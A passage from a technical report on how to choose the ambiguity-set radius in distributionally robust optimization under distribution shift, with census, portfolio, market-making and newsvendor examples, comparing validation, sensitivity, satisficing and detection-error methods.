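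Missing information is harder to overcome. Liu and colleagues found that the relation changed most between California and Puerto Rico for college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. They suspected that language was the reason and added a variable for English proficiency. This reduced XGBoost's loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1 and significantly raised target accuracy for all 22 methods. By the earlier calculation, the Kullback–Leibler radius needed for a valid certificate in Puerto Rico falls by a factor of more than 20, from 0.031 to about 0.0014. That is still about 20 times the radius that protects against sampling error.

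A larger radius could not have done the same. Suppose 70% of a certain type of worker have high incomes in California and 30% do in Puerto Rico. A classifier without language as a feature must treat these workers alike in both places. If it predicts a high income, it is right 70% of the time in California and 30% of the time in Puerto Rico, and predicting a low income reverses the figures. A large enough ball contains both populations, but the most robust classifier for them guesses at random and is right half the time in each.

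Adding English proficiency as a variable brought no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota instead of Puerto Rico. The missing variable depends on the target, and so does the best radius.

The causes can also occur together. In Puerto Rico, tuning on the target helped DRO, so its configuration was part of the problem. But a single missing variable accounted for most of XGBoost's fall in accuracy, so the improvement from tuning does not show that a better radius was all DRO needed.

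### Decisions over time

Many analysts use their models in the same place at a later date, which can be a milder problem than moving to another state. In the New York data, accuracy fell by 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and a change in the relation between features and outcome accounted for only 13% of the fall. Source accuracy predicted target accuracy fairly well, and DRO underperformed. If this one pair of years in one state is typical, analysts who choose a model by cross-validation and use it later in the same place lose comparatively little.

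Other shifts over time are harder to anticipate. In *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026) discuss a real example of a firm predicting which customers will leave. They note that data from the period when a model will be used are often unavailable during its development, and they present DRO as one way to allow for the resulting uncertainty. But the firm must still choose the radius before it knows how its customers will change.

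Dates at least let analysts order their data. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, identify how data are split into training and validation sets as a key issue when distributions change over time. Validating on the most recent months imitates predicting future data, but it keeps the most relevant months out of training.

The problem is more complicated when each decision affects the next. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies market makers, traders who continuously offer to buy and sell an asset and profit from the difference between the two prices. Each trade changes the trader's inventory, which gains or loses value as the price moves. The paper's method trains a trading policy against the worst case over a ball based on the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed version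 of the Wasserstein distance.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two settings that a single radius would combine. Uncertainty tolerance determines how much uncertainty about future markets the trader allows for, and action robustness determines how conservatively the trader responds to the adverse scenarios within that range. In simulations and on market data, action robustness affected the trader's behaviour substantially more. As with the 10,000 DRO models, the size of the set was not the most influential choice, although the comparison again depends on how widely each setting varied.

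Robustness improved performance in liquid markets, where it is easy to find someone to trade with. In illiquid markets, too much robustness could reduce profits because cautious policies missed opportunities to trade.

A small calculation, original to this text, shows how caution can reduce revenue. Suppose the chance that an offer finds a taker is exp(−δ/δ₀), where δ is its distance from the market price and δ₀ is a constant. The expected revenue, δ·exp(−δ/δ₀), is highest at δ = δ₀. A trader who doubles that distance makes 63% fewer trades and earns 26% less. The lower inventory risk may justify the lost revenue in a liquid market, but an illiquid market has few trades to begin with, and the trader may also have to wait longer to get rid of unwanted inventory.

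This finding suggests that, contrary to common intuition, a crisis may not always call for a larger radius. Liquidity often disappears in a crisis, and caution that worked well in calm, liquid markets could then be excessive. A radius validated on calm periods could therefore be too large or too small for a crisis, depending on whether the main danger is a lack of trading partners or a sharp fall in the value of the inventory. Data from calm periods contain little information about either danger.

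## Choosing a radius with information about the shift

Held-out data from a single source cannot identify the best radius for an unknown target, so doing better than cross-validation requires extra information or assumptions. Data from several hospitals or years, for example, can sometimes provide this information. Otherwise, the analyst has to decide which errors matter most or how much performance on the source distribution to give up for robustness.

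### Validation splits that imitate a shift

Ordinary cross-validation assigns observations to folds at random, so the folds all have the same distribution. If the data come from several sites or periods, the analyst can hold out one site or period at a time, train on the others, and choose the radius with the lowest average loss on the held-out data. When holding out a period, the analyst should train only on earlier data.

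Suppose the 100 observations in the ten-dimensional example come from ten sites, ten from each. The mean at each site is μ plus a random deviation whose components have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the decision-maker will apply the decision at a new site of the same kind. Random folds mix the sites, so the training and validation data share most of the site deviations, and five-fold cross-validation selects a radius of about 0.12 on average. Holding out whole sites selects about 0.31, because the training sites' deviations now count as errors. These figures come from a calculation original to this text.

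| Rule | Average radius | Expected cost at a new site |
|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0 | −0.325 |
| Five random folds | 0.12 | −0.351 |
| One site held out at a time | 0.31 | −0.364 |

The costs are calculated with each radius fixed at its average. A radius of 0.31 is close to the best only because the new site resembles the old ones. The site deviations average to zero, so they act like extra sampling error. Holding out sites cannot reveal a change that affects every future site. If the future means averaged 1.4μ, SAA would do better than either tuned radius.

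Many datasets have no labels for sites or periods. Duchi and Namkoong simulated shifts by partitioning the training data, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* builds on their idea. It orders the observations along one dimension with t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar observations close together, and holds out the two ends. For images of waterbirds on land, one end contains mostly birds with longer beaks and the other mostly birds with shorter ones.

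The paper tests the method on two photo datasets with imposed shifts. In one, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In the other, the blond men wear no glasses in training and all wear glasses in testing. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7% on the birds and 72.1% on the faces, compared with 91.7% and 59.8% for group DRO, which allows for no shift within groups. These results support allowing for such shifts, but they provide little evidence about the selection rule. In a separate analysis, increasing the radius from zero raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets, so a cruder rule might have done as well.

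The validation sets can also be very small. The original bird dataset has 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so each held-out fifth contains about 11. At an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is then about 9 percentage points.

The ordering also doesn't indicate how large a shift to expect. If the observations are normally distributed along the axis, the mean of a held-out extreme fifth is 1.75 standard deviations from the mean of the rest. This distance changes only to 1.95 if a tenth is held out, or to 1.6 if half is. The size of the imitated shift therefore depends almost entirely on how spread out the observations are.

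### Estimating the size of a shift from past variation

A model may already perform unevenly across the source data. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use this unevenness to estimate how much future shift to allow for. Their method does not choose a decision. It takes a fitted model and produces prediction sets, such as a range of values for each new case, that should contain the true outcome with a given probability, say 95%. The procedure is as follows:

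1. Choose many random directions in the space of features.
2. For each direction, look at all sufficiently large subsets of the validation data that lie between two cut-offs along it, and find the one in which the prediction sets most often miss the outcome.
3. Widen the prediction sets until they reach 95% coverage in the worst subset for nearly all the directions.
4. Find the radius of the divergence ball that would have required the same widening.

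The last step relies on a simple result. Let the radius ε limit the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1. If a prediction set covers a share b of the source, its lowest coverage over the ball is

$$b-\sqrt{\varepsilon\,b(1-b)},$$

as long as this is positive. Guaranteeing 95% coverage at ε = 0.01 therefore requires about 96.8% coverage on the source.

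Suppose the prediction errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for two thirds of cases and 1.5 for the rest. A range of ±2.37 covers 95% of all cases but only 89% of the harder third. Covering 95% of that third takes ±2.94, which covers 98.1% of all cases and corresponds to a radius of 0.052. A ball containing the distribution of the harder third would need a radius of 2. The estimate of 0.052 is smaller because it reflects only the effect on coverage. If errors at a future site have a standard deviation of 3, ±2.94 covers only 67% of cases there.

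Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on new test images for three datasets. Standard prediction sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. The robust sets covered more on all three datasets without being substantially larger, whether the method sampled directions at random or estimated the worst one by regression or classification.

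By the formula above, the shifts in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both correspond to a radius of at least 0.10. With 10,000 validation images, a radius of about 0.0003 would protect a fixed decision against sampling error. Looking for uneven performance therefore gave useful protection that a theoretical radius would not have. A further test on nine regression datasets is less informative about estimating the radius, because Cauchois and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.01, about the median size of the shifts they imposed.

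The same idea could be used to set the radius for a DRO certificate (this adaptation is original to this text). The analyst would choose the smallest radius whose certificate is at least the average cost in the worst large subset of the validation data. In the ten-dimensional example, suppose a feature known in advance explains a quarter of the variance of every portfolio's return. Ignoring sampling error, protecting the worst third of cases by that feature requires a radius of 0.55, while protecting the worst 90% requires 0.10. The radius therefore depends partly on the variation in the data, but largely on the subset size the analyst chooses.

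With several past environments, an analyst can also measure the distances between them. If the next change comes from the same process as K past changes, and their order carries no information, the probability that it exceeds the largest of them is at most 1/(K + 1). Using the largest past change as the radius therefore requires 19 past changes to guarantee a failure probability of at most 5%, which is more than many organizations have. A change of a new kind, such as a new law, violates the assumption regardless of K.

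Sampling error can also make two environments look further apart than they are. In the ten-dimensional example, two samples of 100 from the same distribution are on average at least 1.31 apart in Wasserstein distance. Comparing only their means reduces the noise, but the difference between two sample means still has a typical length of 0.45. An analyst who used such distances without correcting for sampling error would set a large radius even if the distribution had not changed.

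### Radii that vary with context

A fixed radius may be too small in a turbulent market and too large in a calm one. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trains a neural network to set the radius from current conditions, such as recent returns and volatility. Another network predicts several scenarios for the next day's returns, and these scenarios form the centre of the ball.

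To train the radius, Guo first measures forecast errors on a calibration set and scales them by their usual size. The radius network then learns the 90% quantile of the scaled error for each market state. Its training loss penalizes a radius below the error nine times as heavily as one above it by the same amount. Further training accounts for the losses of the resulting portfolios and penalizes large radii.

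Guo tested the method on 20 large American stocks over 515 trading days. The relevant comparison is with a fixed radius, because both methods use the same scenarios.

| Method | Average radius | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Average loss on the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | – | 6.9% | 0.49 | 2.18% |
| Forecast without robustness | – | −25.2% | −0.74 | 4.74% |
| Fixed radius, chosen by validation | 35.4 | 27.5% | 1.34 | 2.66% |
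| Learned radius | 24.3 | 26.3% | 1.30 | 2.64% |

Robustness made a large difference to the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, but letting the radius vary made almost none. Guo presents the learned radius's smaller average as a reduction in unnecessary conservatism, but a smaller radius is only useful if it leads to better decisions, and the fixed radius earned slightly more. The learned radius did slightly better when prices were falling, but each market regime contains only 129 days.

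The learned radius was also too small. Forecast errors stayed within it on 75.5% of test days, below the 90% target. Guo attributes the shortfall partly to the penalty on large radii, but coverage was still only 75.3% without that penalty. Choosing the model's settings for good decisions may have contributed, and the market may have changed since the calibration period.

The method is weakest if the market changes. The network can recognize states in which past forecasts were unreliable, but it has no errors to learn from in a new kind of state. It also learns the size of a single day's error rather than the distance to a shifted distribution, and that error would be positive even if the forecast distribution were exactly right.

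### Plotting cost against sensitivity

Cross-validation compares radii only by their cost, so it gives no credit for robustness. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, point out that it can therefore select a radius of zero even when the model is highly uncertain. They propose measuring robustness separately, by how fast the worst-case expected cost of a decision rises as the ball starts to grow:

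$$S(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\ \frac{\text{worst-case cost at }\varepsilon\;-\;\text{average cost on the data}}{g(\varepsilon)}.$$

The function g(ε) is ε for some balls and √ε for others. For the ordinary Wasserstein distance with unbounded outcomes and a convex cost, S is the steepness κ from the regularization formula. For the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences, S is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost.

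To choose a radius, the analyst solves the DRO problem for a range of radii, plots average cost against sensitivity, and picks a point on the curve. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) illustrates this with a seller who pays 2 per unit, charges 10, and loses a further 4 for each unit of unmet demand. Demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 10 nine times out of ten, and one with mean 100 otherwise.

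In the sample of 100 demands, SAA has an average cost of −13.2 (a profit of 13.2) and a sensitivity of 211. A chi-squared radius of 0.114 lowers the sensitivity to 190 and raises the cost to −10.3. At a radius of 1.7, the sensitivity is 186 and the cost is −3.3. On these rounded figures, the cost rises by about 0.14 per unit of sensitivity removed going from SAA to the smaller radius, and by about 1.75 going from the smaller to the larger. The plot is strong evidence against the larger radius, but it doesn't settle whether the smaller one is worth the added cost.

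A poor trade-off may also be a reason to change the problem instead of the radius. Gotoh and colleagues add a contract that lets the seller return unsold items for an upfront fee. For an order of 44, the contract lowers the sensitivity from 186 to 178 without changing the expected cost.

The choice of ball can reverse the effect of robustness on the order quantity. A "budgeted" set allows the probability of each outcome to rise by at most a fixed proportion, and its sensitivity is the average cost minus the lowest cost. DRO orders fewer units than SAA with this set and more with the chi-squared set. The next table, original to this report, evaluates the three orders under the demand distribution that generated the data.

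| Order | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost | Expected minus lowest cost | Expected cost if high demand is twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (budgeted set, ε = 0.45) | −16.2 | 151 | 128 | 8.4 |
| 24 (SAA) | −20.4 | 146 | 172 | −1.6 |
| 44 (chi-squared set, ε = 1.7) | −10.3 | 139 | 342 | −10.3 |

The order of 18 is robust by its own measure, but it has a higher expected cost and standard deviation than the SAA order. If high demand becomes twice as likely, it turns a profit into a loss. Increasing the radius of the budgeted set would not help, because the set leads to smaller orders when the danger is a shortage.

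In another example, with 30 industry portfolios, Gotoh and colleagues find that each set gives the best trade-off for its own measure. They recommend monitoring several measures when choosing the radius, which makes a badly chosen set easier to notice. The analyst still has to know which errors to worry about, because sensitivity describes the effect of a small shift but doesn't estimate how large or likely the actual shift is.

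### Setting an acceptable cost

Robust satisficing replaces the radius with a limit τ on the average cost on the data. It looks for the decision x with the smallest k such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h(x,\xi)]\ \le\ \tau+k\,W(Q,\hat P_N)\qquad\text{for every distribution } Q.$$

Here k is the most that the expected cost can exceed the limit per unit of distance from the data. When the regularization formula holds, the smallest possible k for a decision within the limit is its steepness κ(x). The method therefore picks the least sensitive decision within the limit, which is a point on the cost-sensitivity curve.

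In the ten-dimensional example with plentiful data, the lowest possible cost is −0.5. If the user accepts a cost that is higher by a, robust satisficing gives the same decision as DRO with radius

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{2a}.$$

The radius grows with the square root of the extra cost a, so a small extra cost allows a large radius. Giving up 1% of the achievable gain (a = 0.005) corresponds to a radius of 0.10, and giving up 16% (a = 0.08) to a radius of 0.40. With a radius of 0.40, the cost under a target at distance W is at most −0.42 + 0.6W, compared with −0.5 + W for SAA. The robust bound is lower when W exceeds 0.2, so the user can ask whether an adverse shift of that size is plausible.

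Gotoh and colleagues mention another way to choose a DRO radius from an acceptable cost, which is to keep the worst-case cost below a target set by the user. The largest radius that does this shows how much shift the user can withstand. In the same example, a user who needs the cost to stay below −0.18 can use a radius of up to 0.40.

Managers may find it easier to state an acceptable cost than a Wasserstein distance. But the acceptable cost does not depend on the shift, so two firms with the same data and the same acceptable cost get the same decision even if one faces a much more volatile market. Robust satisficing had mixed results in the newsvendor experiments of Li and colleagues.

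### Detection-error probabilities

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent judge the size of a set by whether the available data could distinguish its worst-case model from the reference model. They developed the approach for macroeconomic models, where the data are often short time series. In place of a radius they usually set a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and each penalty implies a worst-case model. The analyst proceeds as follows:

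1. Compute the worst-case model for a candidate penalty or radius.
2. Simulate many samples of the same length as the real data, half from the reference model and half from the worst-case model.
3. For each sample, pick the model with the higher likelihood, and record how often this is the wrong one.
4. Adjust the penalty or radius until the error rate reaches a chosen level, such as 10% or 20%.

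An error rate of 50% means that the models are indistinguishable, and a rate near zero means that the data would almost certainly have ruled out the worst-case model. The reasoning is that a decision-maker needs to consider only the models that the data cannot rule out.

In the ten-dimensional example, the worst case at radius ε moves the mean by ε. With N observations, the error rate is Φ(−ε√N/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An error rate of 10% therefore corresponds to

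$$\varepsilon=\frac{2.56}{\sqrt N},$$

which is 0.26 for 100 observations and 0.026 for 10,000. The first is almost the same as the radius of 0.25 that gave valid certificates in 95% of samples.

Like a theoretical radius, this one shrinks as source data accumulate. It protects against errors in a model of the past, but a future change can be large enough to detect easily with the same amount of data. In the census example, an XGBoost classifier had an error rate of 18.3% in California and 28.6% in Puerto Rico. With about 110 records, a test of which error rate applies would be wrong 10% of the time, and the classifier was trained on 20,000. Hansen and Sargent's reasoning would exclude a shift of this size, even though it would occur if the classifier were used in Puerto Rico.

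A different choice of N makes the method more relevant to shift (this variant is original to this text). Suppose a firm monitors its results and revises its decision after every 20 new observations. Setting N = 20 gives a radius of 0.57, the size of a shift that the firm would fail to detect 10% of the time before its next revision. This radius does not shrink as the historical record grows, but it gives no guarantee against larger shifts, which can cause losses before the firm can respond.

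### Comparing the methods

| Method | Information needed | Aim | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding out sites or periods | several past environments | low cost in a similar new environment | a change that affects all future environments |
| Holding out the ends of an ordering | features that vary in a relevant way | accuracy for small groups under shift | a shift along a different axis |
| Robust validation | uneven past performance, a minimum subset size | valid prediction sets under shift | future cases harder than any large past subset |
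| Distances between environments | many comparable past changes | a ball that contains the target | too few changes, or a change of a new kind |
| Learned radius | past forecast errors in similar conditions | low portfolio loss, with calibrated errors | unfamiliar conditions |
| Cost-sensitivity curve | a judgment about which errors matter | a chosen balance of cost and robustness | the wrong measure of sensitivity |
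| Robust satisficing | an acceptable cost | limited fragility at that cost | a budget unrelated to the shift |
| Detection-error probability | a likelihood model, a tolerated error rate | protection against models the data cannot rule out | a change that past data would have ruled out |

Past environments, judgments and limits on lost source performance differ in how much information they provide about the target. Past sites are informative if the next site resembles them, and an analyst can check whether the past sites resembled each other. A limit on lost source performance restricts how much the user gives up for robustness, but it contains no information about the target.

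The two-target argument applies to all of these methods. In the ten-dimensional example with plentiful data, the best radius is 0.4 for a target mean of 0.6μ and zero for a target mean of 1.4μ. Given the same past data, settings and budget, however, each method selects the same radius for both targets. The two shifts are equally large, so even knowing the size of the shift exactly would not determine the best radius.

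Information about the direction of the shift would help. Suppose the analyst believes that the target mean is 0.6μ with probability p and 1.4μ otherwise. The radius with the lowest average cost is then 0.8p − 0.4, or zero if p is at most one half. This gives a radius of 0.2 if the analyst considers the unfavourable shift three times as likely as the favourable one, and SAA if the analyst considers them equally likely.
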